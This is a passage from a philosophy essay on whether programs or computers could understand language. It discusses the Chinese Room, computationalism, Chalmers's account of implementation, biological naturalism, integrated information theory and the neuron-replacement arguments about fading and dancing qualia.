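Chalmers could reply that anti-zombies only seem conceivable. He replies this way to a related argument, on the grounds that if zombies are conceivable and conceivability guarantees possibility, then careful reasoning shows that the physical facts don't necessitate consciousness. Frankish objects that a physicalist can start from anti-zombies and prove in the same way that zombies only seem conceivable. It also doesn't matter if anti-zombies are harder to imagine. It is harder to imagine Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury as the same person than as different people, but Frankish considers both equally conceivable in the relevant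 sense. He concludes that defenders of zombies need a separate reason to think that anti-zombies are incoherent. If that reason alone shows that consciousness isn't physical, the zombie argument is unnecessary.

In *Why phenomenal zombies are conceivable whereas anti-zombies are not*, Sepetyi sides with Chalmers. He argues that the idea of an anti-zombie is plausibly incoherent unless we could deduce the facts about experience from the physical facts by reasoning alone. A physicalist who says we could must deny that zombies are conceivable, and then doesn't need anti-zombies. If Sepetyi is right, the zombie and anti-zombie cases aren't symmetrical, though the physicalist's position still depends on whether that deduction is possible.

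### The same contest over programs

The Chinese Room has a similar pair of cases, although neither Searle nor Frankish presents them this way. In one world, something runs program *P* and nothing there understands. In the other, something runs *P* and understands, and its understanding consists entirely in running *P*. If the first world is possible, running *P* isn't sufficient for understanding. If the second is possible, and understanding has the same nature in every world, running *P* is sufficient in every world. At most one of these worlds is possible, but many people find both easy to describe.

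Conceiving of the second world requires more than conceiving of anti-zombies. An anti-zombie shares all our physical properties, so Frankish needs only that each of its experiences is identical to some physical event. But two systems that run the same program may have almost nothing else in common. Even if one machine's understanding is identical to a particular event in its circuits, a set of beer cans running the same program might not understand anything. For program sufficiency, we have to conceive that understanding depends only on the program, not on the material. This is very close to conceiving that strong AI is true, so someone who doubts strong AI can reasonably doubt that we have conceived it.

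Searle's example has its own difficulty, because we have to imagine that the whole system lacks understanding, not just the operator. Someone who thinks that understanding consists in running *P* will say that we have described the room incompletely, as if we had imagined a glass of H₂O and added that it contains no water.

Even if the room without understanding is possible, this wouldn't distinguish programs from brains. If zombies are possible too, a working human brain doesn't guarantee consciousness in every possible world, and if understanding requires consciousness, it doesn't guarantee understanding either. Searle could accept this and still say that brains cause minds, because he is talking about causes in the actual world. But someone who thinks the right program is sufficient for understanding under the actual laws of nature could say the same about programs. To show that brains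 produce understanding and programs don't, Searle needs a claim about those laws, which he can't establish by imagining a world where they may not hold.

A consistent description is more useful against someone who claims that what it describes makes no sense. In 1984 Searle called it a conceptual truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. If he is right, the idea of a program whose running amounts to understanding should contain a contradiction, and it is fair to ask him where it is. Kurzweil, who accused Searle of contradicting himself, should likewise be able to find a contradiction in the idea of a room that answers in Chinese without understanding the language. Chalmers, whom Frankish quotes on this point, puts the burden of proof on people who say that a description is logically impossible.

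Even if someone met that challenge, we still wouldn't know which of the two worlds is possible. The claim that some digital computer could understand doesn't depend on the answer, since it isn't a claim about every possible world. But a consistent description can't establish that claim, just as a consistent story about a ship that travels faster than light can't show that the laws of physics allow one.

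## The case from a general theory of mind

A defender of strong AI can also start from a theory of what mental states are. The most direct argument of this kind is short:

1. Mental states are computational roles. To understand Chinese, for instance, is to have internal states that play the right parts in the right computation.
2. A digital computer with the right program can fill any computational role.
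3. So a digital computer with the right program can have any mental state, including an understanding of Chinese.

The argument is valid, but Premise 1, computationalism, is so close to the conclusion that nobody who doubts the conclusion will accept it without separate support. Its defenders usually argue first that mental states are causal roles (functionalism) and then that these roles are computational.

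### Octopuses, hearts and carburettors

In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam supported the first step with multiple realisability, the idea that differently built creatures can have the same mental state. He was arguing against people who identified pain with a particular kind of brain state. An octopus seems to feel pain, although its brain evolved separately from ours and has a very different layout, and a Martian might feel pain without any neurons. Pain would play the same role in all these creatures, in that bodily damage typically causes it and the creature tries to make it stop.

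The octopus is weak evidence about computers, since its brain also consists of living neurons, and the Martian is imaginary. The neuroscientist Anil Seth cautions in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) that even if a mental state can occur in several materials, some materials may not be able to support it.

Something can also be realisable in more than one material without being realisable by running a program. Surgeons can replace a heart with a pump made of plastic and metal, so hearts are multiply realisable, but no computer pumps blood by running a simulation of a heart. In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle used carburettors as his example. Manufacturers can make them out of brass or steel but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. In principle, you could make a computer out of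 pigeons trained to peck in the right order, because a computer needs only something that can count as 0s and 1s.

The computationalist therefore has to show that mental states are unlike pumping blood. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, claims that they are organisational invariants, meaning that they depend only on a system's pattern of causal organisation. Digestion is not an organisational invariant, because Chalmers's desktop computer could run whatever computation a stomach runs without digesting anything. Adding seems to be one, and *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contrasts a simulated calculator, which really does add, with a simulated hurricane, which gets nobody wet.

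Even this example is disputable, because Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add and that people add by using them. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) replied to Chalmers that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. The best-known argument on Chalmers's side is a thought experiment in which silicon parts replace a person's neurons one at a time.

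### Why the roles might be computational

Jerry Fodor's main reason for the second step was that computation shows how a physical process can move between thoughts in ways that fit their meanings. If you believe that the bakery is closed on Sundays and that today is Sunday, you conclude that the bakery is closed today. A machine can reach the same conclusion from the sentences "if today is Sunday, the bakery is closed today" and "today is Sunday" by following the rule "whenever you find 'if P then Q' and also 'P', write 'Q'". The machine only has to detect the shapes of the sentences, yet the rule never leads from true sentences to a false one. Logicians have shown that, within known limits, rules like this can capture the relations of meaning on which valid inference depends. Fodor proposed that the brain works this way on sentences in an inner "language of thought".

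Searle understood why people are attracted to the idea that the mind works by running programs. A person can consciously do long division by the same method a machine uses without consciousness. It is then natural to suppose that the brain unconsciously runs many other programs, for seeing or for understanding language, and that psychologists could discover them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcin Milkowski (2017) considers this approach fruitful and thinks that most objections to it misrepresent it.

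If psychologists do discover these programs, they will have shown that people think by computing, but not that everything that computes in the same way thinks. Chalmers treats these as two theses, computational explanation and computational sufficiency. Searle also distinguished strong AI from "cognitivism", the view that the brain is a digital computer, and noted that many people accept cognitivism but not strong AI. Fodor was one of them, since he thought a program also needed the right causal connections to the world. By 2005 he also doubted that computation explains all of thinking. He argued that separate computational modules in the brain can't explain inferences that may draw on anything a person knows, such as a detective's judgment about whether a muddy boot matters.

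Georges Rey tried to make the computational account more believable by describing what the Chinese Room leaves out. He sketched a "modest mind", a system that takes in information, reasons from it and decides what to do, instead of just matching answers to questions. He thought a detailed enough description would remove the impression that nothing in the room could understand. Such a description may well do so for readers who already think of reasoning and deciding as computational roles. But Rey also holds that a person's mental states get their meaning partly from their causal relations to the world. On that view, a program could help a suitably connected computer understand, but running the same program would not guarantee understanding in every system.

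### Roles a digital computer might not fill

Premise 2 is safe if "computational" means whatever a digital computer can compute. But then premise 1 makes a stronger claim about minds, because brains may do things that digital computers can't. Copeland suggested in 2002 that the brain might have basic operations that no clerk could carry out by hand, and genuine randomness is a possible example. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in 1994 that no Turing machine can simulate certain neural networks whose connection strengths are real numbers. Seth adds that brains may depend on continuous electromagnetic fields and fine differences in timing, whereas a Turing machine's computation depends only on the order of its steps, not how long they take.

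Sprevak pointed out that if the brain computes something no Turing machine can, the Chinese Room argument doesn't apply to the brain's program. But an ordinary digital computer couldn't run that program, so the functionalist would escape Searle's argument only by giving up the conclusion that a digital computer could have a mind.

In 1987, Daniel Dennett wrote that programming "is precisely what could give something a mind", but he thought it "empirically unlikely" that the right programs could run on anything except organic brains. Someone who agrees with him on both points can accept that running the right program is enough for understanding and still doubt that a digital computer will ever understand.

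### Searle's wall

The direct argument also assumes there is a fact about which programs an object runs. Searle denied this in his 1990 lecture. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same form as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs, so strong AI would imply that the wall understands Chinese.

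Putnam, who had by then turned against functionalism, published a proof of something similar in 1988. Chalmers (1996) explains it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* using a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from outside keep changing, so the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call the states it passes through in those seven minutes s₁ to s₇, then define *a* as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and *b* as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through *abababa*, as the machine requires.

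Chalmers answers that going through the right sequence once is not enough. For an object to run a program, its causal structure has to mirror the program's formal structure. There must be a mapping *f* from the object's physical states to the machine's states such that, for every rule P → Q of the machine:

if the object were in any physical state *s* with *f*(*s*) = P, this would reliably cause it to enter a state *s*′ with *f*(*s*′) = Q.

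The rock fails this test. If someone had lit a fire beside it at 12:02, it would probably have ended up in a state that belongs to neither group.

Machines with inputs have to meet a similar condition for every combination of state and input. A desk lamp with a push button is a two-state machine of this kind:

| State now | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Press | On |
| Off | No press | Off |
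| On | Press | Off |
| On | No press | On |

Here *f* maps every physical state in which the lamp is dark to "off", whether the lamp is warm, cold or dusty, and every state in which it is lit to "on". All four rows have to be true of the lamp even on a day when nobody touches it, and they are true of a working lamp. You could record a rock's vibrations for a minute, call some of them "presses", and group its other states so that it seems to have followed the table. But there is no reason to think the rock would still have followed it if the "presses" had come at different times.

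Ned Block and John Haugeland gave similar answers to Searle in 2002. Haugeland added that a symbol must be something a process can reliably write and read back, which rules out a chance pattern in a wall.

Searle had conceded that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result that everything runs every program. His deeper objection was that physics contains no symbols, so a physical state is computational only relative to someone who interprets it that way. But Chalmers's condition depends only on which states cause which, not on symbols. One computer may run a text editor and a clock at once, and people can choose which computation to look for, but interpreting a broken lamp differently can't make it follow the table. If Searle insists that the word "computational" still implies an observer, a functionalist can drop the word and still appeal to the causal pattern.

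### Too loose and too strict

Chalmers found that his condition for running a simple machine was still too easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock that reliably passes through a series of states and a dial that stays where it is set. By grouping combinations of clock and dial states, you can show that the object runs every machine that has no inputs. If the object also records its inputs, it runs every simple machine that would give the same outputs. For example, suppose one machine always prints 0, and another checks whether each number it receives is prime but prints 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine would also count as running the second. If minds depended on machines of this kind, any two people who behaved alike would have the same mental states, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

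Chalmers concluded that such machines are the wrong model for a mind because their states have no parts. He therefore turned to machines whose overall state has many components, each of which must correspond to a different region of the physical system. A machine with 1,000 components and ten possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ overall states, and every one must reliably lead to the right successor. There is no reason to think Searle's wall meets so many conditions.

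A few false cases remain. An object could satisfy the condition by copying its entire previous state into each of its components at every step. With three components, it would triple in size each time and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps, soon outgrowing the known universe. Someone who defends only lawful sufficiency can ignore such an object if the laws of nature rule it out. A defender of program sufficiency must either accept that it would understand or find a better definition of running a program. Chalmers thought it shouldn't count as running the program but left the improved definition for future work.

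Chalmers's condition may also be too strict. Many computers use virtual memory, which moves data between physical locations as space becomes free, so the data has no fixed region. He suggested ways to allow for this. Derek Shiller (2024), whose argument Seth reports, raises a more general problem. Functionalists need rules about what counts as a part, because without them a bucket of water might briefly have the organisation of a brain. But Shiller argues that present artificial neural networks don't satisfy the rules he considers reasonable.

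Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against appealing to what an object *would* have done. He claims that, over a limited period, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given machine running a given program on a given input. If that sequence is enough for conscious experience, then every open physical system has it. Tim Maudlin had raised a related worry in 1989. Cutting a connection that a system isn't using changes what the system would have done, but it is hard to believe that it changes what the system is experiencing.

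These objections are more troubling for a theory of experience than for a theory of understanding. If someone answers one question in Chinese correctly but could not have answered any other, she doesn't understand Chinese. As Chalmers says, a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but it would not be a cognitive system.

### Recipes and cakes

This account of running a program bears on Searle's 1984 argument about syntax and semantics, which Chalmers parodied. In the parody, recipes are only syntax, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. But a cake made by following a recipe can be crumbly even though the recipe isn't. Similarly, a program on a shelf does nothing, but a computer running it is a physical system with many causes and effects.

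The parody shows that Searle can't infer what a running program lacks from what a written program lacks, but not that a running program has what a mind needs. A recipe specifies flour and eggs, and you won't get a cake if you follow the same steps with sand. A program, however, doesn't specify what the machine running it is made of. Searle can therefore say that understanding, like crumbliness, depends on what a thing is made of, and Chalmers has to answer that understanding depends only on how the thing is organised.

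### The population of China

In 1978 Block imagined the population of China doing the work of a brain. Each citizen has a telephone and a list of numbers. Some citizens start by calling the people on their lists, and everyone who receives a call then calls the people on their own list. Nobody needs to speak. The lists make the pattern of calls match the pattern of neural activity in someone who is in pain. Functionalists seem committed to saying that the nation would be in pain, even if every citizen felt fine.

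This case is harder for functionalists than the Chinese Room in two respects. They can't object that Block chose the wrong program, because the nation has the organisation of a brain, or that he asked about the wrong individual, because he asks about the nation as a whole. They can still distrust the intuition that the nation feels nothing, as they distrust intuitions about the room.

Block was mainly interested in how mental states feel. Someone could agree that the nation would feel no pain and still hold that, with different lists, it would understand Chinese. Anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness cannot take this position.

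### Biological naturalism

Searle's view, which he called biological naturalism, was that brain processes cause conscious states and that these states are higher-level features of the brain. The strongest form of his case starts from known biology. Brains produce minds, and nobody expects a program to secrete bile or carry out photosynthesis, so it would be surprising if the mind were the one biological product for which the material made no difference.

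Searle's view is incomplete because he never said which of the brain's causal powers matter. Pinker thought that they seemed to lie in the patterns of connection between neurons, which would favour Searle's opponents. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds a puzzle about evolution. Searle allows that a system could behave just as we do and understand nothing, but natural selection acts only on behaviour, so it isn't clear why understanding would have evolved. Searle could reasonably answer that understanding may be how animals came to produce intelligent behaviour, even if a machine could produce the same behaviour in another way, just as birds evolved wings that flap although aeroplanes fly without flapping.

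Seth (2025) supplies much of the missing biology. He defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He doesn't claim to have disproved computationalism, and he accepts that an artefact might be conscious if it were sufficiently like a living thing.

One of his main arguments is that the brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Neurons signal with nitric oxide, which spreads freely through cell membranes, so silicon replacements would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Neurons also fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Something similar happened in electronics when Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to find configurations for reprogrammable chips. Some configurations worked only because of where the components lay in relation to the chip's power supply. Others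 depended on room temperature, which Thompson tried to overcome by evolving his chips in fridges set to different temperatures.

Seth also uses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 distinction between immortal and mortal computation. Ordinary software is immortal because it can outlast any machine that runs it. Keeping it separate from the hardware requires constant error correction, which uses energy. Because brains are so energy-efficient, Seth infers that they can't be computing in this way. If they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, meaning inseparable from the tissue that carries them out.

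These are good reasons to doubt that engineers could replace the brain's material and leave everything else unchanged, but they don't show that consciousness depends on the details that would change. Thompson's configurations depended on particular physical conditions, but an ordinary circuit might do the same job regardless of the temperature of the room. Likewise, understanding may be a job that the brain does in an entangled way but that something else could do differently.

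Several replies to Seth dispute the importance he gives to life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* doubts that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious, citing hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and unexpected abilities in very simple systems. The LessWrong discussion traces much of Seth's positive case to the free energy principle, roughly the idea that living things survive by keeping their sensations close to what they predict, and argues that the principle, if correct, makes conscious language models more likely. But Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, found a prize-winning essay by Seth on the same theme "rigorous and compelling".

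### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who introduced integrated information theory in 2004, also thinks consciousness depends on causal structure, but not on the structure that a program specifies. His measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much more causal power a system's physical parts have together than separately. A network whose signals travel only forwards has a Φ of zero, whatever the network does.

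A network without feedback loops can give the same answers as one with loops, for any fixed number of steps, if it has a separate layer for each step. But according to the theory, only the network with loops could be conscious. Supporters of the theory hold that hardware wired like a brain might be conscious, but that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated an entire human brain, because its transistors affect one another in much the same way whatever program it runs.

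Chalmers and Tononi therefore disagree about which causal structure counts. When a computer simulates a brain, the contents of its memory affect one another, through the processor, in the same pattern as the neurons. Chalmers thinks this pattern is enough for consciousness, while Tononi looks at how the physical components themselves affect one another. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out a strange consequence of Tononi's theory, that a large grid of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

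### Evidence that could favour computationalism

People are alive, have neurons and feedback loops, and process information in ways that psychologists can model as computation. Observing that these features accompany understanding can't show which of them understanding depends on. Cases in which one feature changes while the others stay the same would provide better evidence.

Seth describes measures that could help. A higher-level description of a system is "causally closed" if lower-level details add nothing to our ability to predict or control what happens at the higher level. Engineers design computers so that this is true of software, which is why programmers can ignore individual transistors. If patterns of neural firing turned out to be causally closed, so that the chemistry inside each neuron made no further difference, computationalism would become more plausible. If the chemistry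 did make a further difference, biological naturalism would gain support. Some research on anaesthesia suggests that people lose consciousness when connections and the flow of information in the cortex break down, which fits both computationalism and integrated information theory.

If a digital computer can have the right pattern of organisation by running a program, evidence of this kind could support lawful sufficiency, and with it the two weaker claims. It could not establish program sufficiency, which also requires that understanding *is* the pattern.

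Scientists sometimes establish identities of this sort. Chemists concluded that water is H₂O because this explains how water behaves, and a separate law connecting H₂O with water would explain nothing more. A computationalist could argue that a law connecting a computation with understanding is just as redundant once the computation explains everything that people who understand Chinese can do. Opponents who think understanding requires consciousness will say that the computation hasn't explained how understanding feels. Chalmers himself thinks zombies are possible, so he can defend lawful sufficiency for consciousness but not program sufficiency.

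If understanding requires consciousness, the theories have these consequences for the four claims:

| Theory | Program sufficiency | Lawful sufficiency | Computer understanding | Artefact understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding is a computation | True | True | True | True |
| A law of nature connects a computation with understanding | False | True | True | True |
| Searle's biological naturalism | False | False | Open | True |
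| Seth's biological naturalism | False | False | Unlikely on present hardware | Possible if the artefact is lifelike |
| Integrated information theory | False | False | Not on conventional hardware | Possible |

The first two rows assume that a digital computer could run the computation. The last two rows apply only if understanding requires consciousness. If it doesn't, Seth and Tononi could both be right about consciousness, and a digital computer that felt nothing might still understand Chinese.

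## The case from copying a brain

A Chinese speaker's brain already does whatever understanding Chinese requires. If programmers could copy that brain closely enough, they might produce understanding without knowing what understanding is.

Critics at Berkeley and MIT put what Searle called the brain simulator reply to him before he published his argument. Their program would simulate every neuron firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker as she reads a story in Chinese and answers questions about it. It would have no scripts about restaurants. If the program works just as her brain does, they asked, how could we deny that it understands the story without denying that she does?

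Searle found this an odd reply from supporters of strong AI, because he thought their whole idea was that you can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then changed the story so that the operator opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes. Each connection stands for a synapse, a junction between neurons, in the Chinese speaker's brain. Once the operator has turned on the right taps, the answer comes out at the end of the pipes. Searle thought it obvious that neither the operator nor the pipes understand Chinese. He concluded that the program simulates "the wrong things about the brain", because it copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

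The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's evidence here differs from that in the original story, where he could appeal to the operator's report of understanding nothing. Pipes can't report anything, so he has to rely on the intuition that plumbing doesn't understand. Kurzweil answered that a brain works by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are just as meaningless in themselves.

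To get beyond this exchange of intuitions, a defender of the reply needs three claims:

1. A computer can compute everything about a brain that matters to its mental states.
2. Any system with the same causal organisation as a brain has the same mental states.
3. A computer running a suitable simulation has that organisation.

Together, the three claims imply that a computer could understand Chinese by simulating the brain of someone who does. Each claim could be false even if the other two are true.

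### Whether a brain is computable

People often support the first claim with the Church-Turing thesis, which grew out of Alonzo Church and Alan Turing's separate work in 1936. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules, given unlimited paper and time. In his 1990 lecture on whether the brain is a digital computer, Searle himself said it followed trivially from this thesis that computers can simulate brains.

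Copeland has argued in several papers that this is a misreading. The thesis concerns what a human clerk can calculate, not what other physical systems can do. To apply it to the brain, we would already have to know that a patient clerk could work out by rule everything the brain does.

Sprevak found another gap in 2007. For the thesis's purposes, two machines are equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, even if one multiplies 7 by 8 by adding up seven eights and the other looks up the answer in a table. So even if a Turing machine could match every answer a brain gives, it might not go through anything like the brain's steps, and the third claim would then be false of it.

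The better support for the first claim is that scientists have found no process in a neuron that a computer clearly couldn't approximate to any desired precision. The neural networks that no Turing machine can simulate need connection strengths that are exact to infinitely many decimal places. Real neurons work in warm, wet surroundings where molecules jostle at random, so details much finer than this noise are unlikely to matter. A digital copy would soon drift away from the original, because small differences grow, as they do in weather forecasts. But random molecular motion also makes a brain's activity drift, and this doesn't make a person stop understanding Chinese.

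Penrose rejects the first claim. Whereas Searle thought that a computer could simulate a brain without having a mind, Penrose thinks that a computer can't even simulate everything a mathematician does. His argument, which he developed in two books in 1989 and 1994, uses a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Roughly, it goes like this:

1. Suppose some program *F* generates all the truths of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish.
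2. By Gödel's theorem, if *F* is consistent, there is a true statement *G* that *F* can't prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
4. So she can establish something that *F* can't, which contradicts the supposition.

The standard reply is that step 3 is too strong. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove that conditional too. To conclude that *G* is true, the mathematician has to know that *F* is consistent. But *F* would be an enormous program that captured all her mathematical abilities, and she couldn't tell by inspecting it that it never produces a contradiction. It might well produce one, since good mathematicians have sometimes trusted axioms that turned out to be inconsistent.

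Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes and are entitled to trust their methods. Even if so, trusting your methods is different from knowing that a particular program captures them. You could be running *F* and never be able to find out. Most logicians and philosophers who have written about the argument reject it for reasons like this. Their reply removes Penrose's objection to the first claim but doesn't show that the brain is computable.

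### One neuron at a time

The best-known support for the second claim comes from imagining a brain gradually becoming a machine. In his commentary on Searle's 1980 paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your brain cells with integrated circuits, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. On Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He found this astonishing and asked whether Searle thought of intentionality as a substance that the brain secretes and that chemists might test for in a tissue sample.

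David Cole and Robert Foelber also explored neuron replacement in 1984. Cole's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the idea with the Chinese Room. A patient called Otto has a disease that disables his neurons one by one, and surgeons fit an artificial neuron beside each. Searle controls the artificial neurons by radio from the room, without Otto's knowledge. When Otto's other neurons stimulate an artificial one, a light comes on, Searle follows his program to work some valves and switches, and the artificial neuron releases its chemicals. If it does this just as the old neuron did, the rest of Otto's nervous system carries on as before. Searle doesn't know what Otto is talking about, but it is hard to say at what point Otto himself would stop knowing what he is talking about.

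In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle considered several possible results of replacing a patient's brain with silicon chips. The chips might preserve his mental life along with his behaviour. He might stay conscious but gradually become paralysed. Or his consciousness might shrink while his behaviour stayed the same. In the last case, doctors hold up a red object and ask the patient what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, out of his control, "I see a red object in front of me."

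### Fading qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) uses replacement to argue that silicon would make no difference to consciousness. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. He defends the principle of organisational invariance, under which any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious one, specified in enough detail, has exactly the same kind of experiences. The detail must be enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. For a brain, the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

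The first of his two arguments runs as follows:

1. Suppose the principle is false, and that a silicon system with your organisation, called Robot, experiences nothing at all.
2. Between you and Robot there is a series of systems, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job. They all have the same organisation, so they all behave as you do.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience either disappears suddenly or fades.
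4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron destroys a whole field of vivid experience.
5. If it fades, somebody in the middle of the series has faint experiences but is sure that they are vivid.
6. Both results are very implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

Chalmers objects that if experience disappeared suddenly, the laws connecting brains with experience would contain a jump unlike any in the known fundamental laws. The jump would also come at an arbitrary point. Experimenters could narrow that point down to a few molecules by replacing the neuron in stages.

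He illustrates fading with Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, which he hears as a distant rumble. Joe is conscious and rational, but he is wrong about nearly all of his own experience. When people fall asleep, their experience also fades, but so does their ability to talk about it. Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is intact.

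Chalmers admits that both fading and sudden disappearance of experience are logically possible, and he offers the thought experiment as "a plausibility argument", not a proof. He comes closest to showing an absurdity when he answers Searle's example of the horrified patient. The patient's remaining neurons fire exactly as they would if he were enjoying the game, so nothing happening in them corresponds to his amazement or his wish to cry out, and Searle surely doesn't think the silicon produces these feelings. This is a strong objection to Searle in particular, because he held that neurons cause mental states by what they do. But it rules out only the horrified patient, not someone like Joe, who forms no new beliefs about his experience as it fades.

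How implausible Joe is depends on why people are usually right about their own experiences. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports a 2023 objection by Ned Block, who thinks it natural to say that Joe's introspection is malfunctioning. Chalmers denies this because Joe has the same organisation as a healthy person. Block replies that this assumes what Chalmers has to prove, namely that a difference in material alone can't be a malfunction.

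Mogensen also thinks there may be an alternative to consciousness suddenly disappearing or fading. Suppose sculptors replace the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anybody else. If consciousness is a pattern of specifically *brain* activity, something similar could happen as silicon replaces neurons. Halfway along, it would be indeterminate whether Joe has your vivid experience, but he would definitely not have a fainter one. Nobody in the series would then be both definitely conscious and wrong about their experience.

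This reply requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers doubt are possible. It also faces a problem if the surgeons begin by replacing all the neurons that handle vision. If Joe then loses his visual experience and keeps the rest, he is definitely conscious and doesn't know that he is blind. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that the parts of an experience depend on the whole, so that Joe's hearing can't remain definitely conscious once it is indeterminate whether the overall pattern still counts as brain activity. He presents this as a plausible assumption for a defender of a biological theory, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

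### Dancing qualia

Even if fading is impossible, a silicon copy of you might have different experiences from yours, such as seeing blue where you see red. The second argument is against this possibility:

1. Suppose a silicon system with your organisation sees blue where you see red.
2. Take the systems between you and it at which surgeons have replaced 10 percent of the brain, 20 percent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue, so two neighbours in this series must have noticeably different experiences.
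3. These neighbours differ in at most a tenth of their parts. Start with one of them, install the other's version of that tenth as a backup circuit, and add a switch between the two circuits.
4. Flipping the switch back and forth changes the person's experience each time.
5. But the person's organisation stays the same, so they notice nothing, even while paying full attention to the colour.

Chalmers considers this "only just" logically possible, and in 1995 he thought it even less plausible than fading. The same switch also counts against the view that Robot experiences nothing, since vivid experiences would then alternate with faint ones. He accepts that the argument doesn't rule out very slight differences in colour, differences at the unattended edge of vision, or differences that depend on a system's speed or history.

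Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds it "not at all absurd" that introspection would miss a real change in experience if what reaches the front of the brain is exactly the same before and after the switch. This seems right. Our evidence that people notice large changes in their experience comes only from cases where the change also affects what their brains do next. The switch is designed to prevent that effect, so these cases are weak evidence about the switch. According to Mogensen, Chalmers had come to regard fading qualia as the stronger argument by 2010.

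Chalmers has a good answer to part of this. If qualia can change unnoticed, yours might be changing now, because the molecules in your brain change all the time while its organisation stays much the same. He sees no principled reason why switching to silicon should affect qualia if these changes don't. A biological naturalist could reply that a neuron with new molecules is still a living neuron, while a chip never was, but this doesn't explain why experience should depend on that difference.

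Surgeons couldn't settle the matter by installing the switch. Chalmers predicts, surely correctly, that he would report a constant shade of red, and he thinks this evidence would be "hard to seriously dispute". But he would report the same thing if his experience had changed, because the two circuits have the same effects on his speech.

The two arguments make the second claim more credible without proving it. Anyone who says that material matters has to accept a jump in the laws of nature, an indeterminate kind of consciousness, or rational people who are badly wrong about their own minds. How much this counts against that view depends on how much you trust introspection in a brain that is partly silicon.

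### Whether silicon could do a neuron's job

All these stories assume that a chip can do exactly what a neuron does. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that this is much less likely than philosophers have supposed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists her among several recent critics who question how widespread multiple realisability is.

Cao's main point is that what a neuron does limits which materials could replace it. If a neuron only had to switch on and off, many materials would work. But neurons respond to a range of chemicals, including some also involved in their metabolism, and they change themselves as they work. Cao counts these internal changes among a neuron's outputs because they affect how it will respond later. The whole neuron may not even be the right unit to replace, since a single branch can release chemicals without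 affecting the cell body. Other cells matter too. Astrocytes, star-shaped cells that support neurons, help control the startle response in fruit flies.

Speed adds a further limit, because a response that comes too late often serves a different function or none. Cao notes that simulating the interaction of two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes a huge amount of computing, so a simulation that is possible in theory may be impossible in the time and space available in the universe. She compares a silicon brain to a green one. The brain's colour doesn't affect how it functions, but probably no set of green materials could do everything the brain does, so the laws of nature may still rule out a green duplicate.

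None of this contradicts organisational invariance, as Cao and Mogensen point out. The principle implies only that *if* something has your brain's organisation, it has your experiences. Chalmers makes the same point about neurons that do something uncomputable. If silicon can't reproduce your organisation, the principle could be true without supporting the case for a silicon mind.

However, the copy may not need every detail. Living brains keep working while their cells and chemicals change, and Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares the patterns that persist to the spiral shape of a tornado. If understanding depends on such patterns, engineers could ignore much of the chemistry beneath them. Cao doubts that such patterns exist for the mind as a whole, though she is more optimistic about copying narrow abilities. But a simplified copy would not share the brain's fine-grained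 organisation, so its builders would need evidence that the missing details didn't matter.

### Storms, milk and simulations

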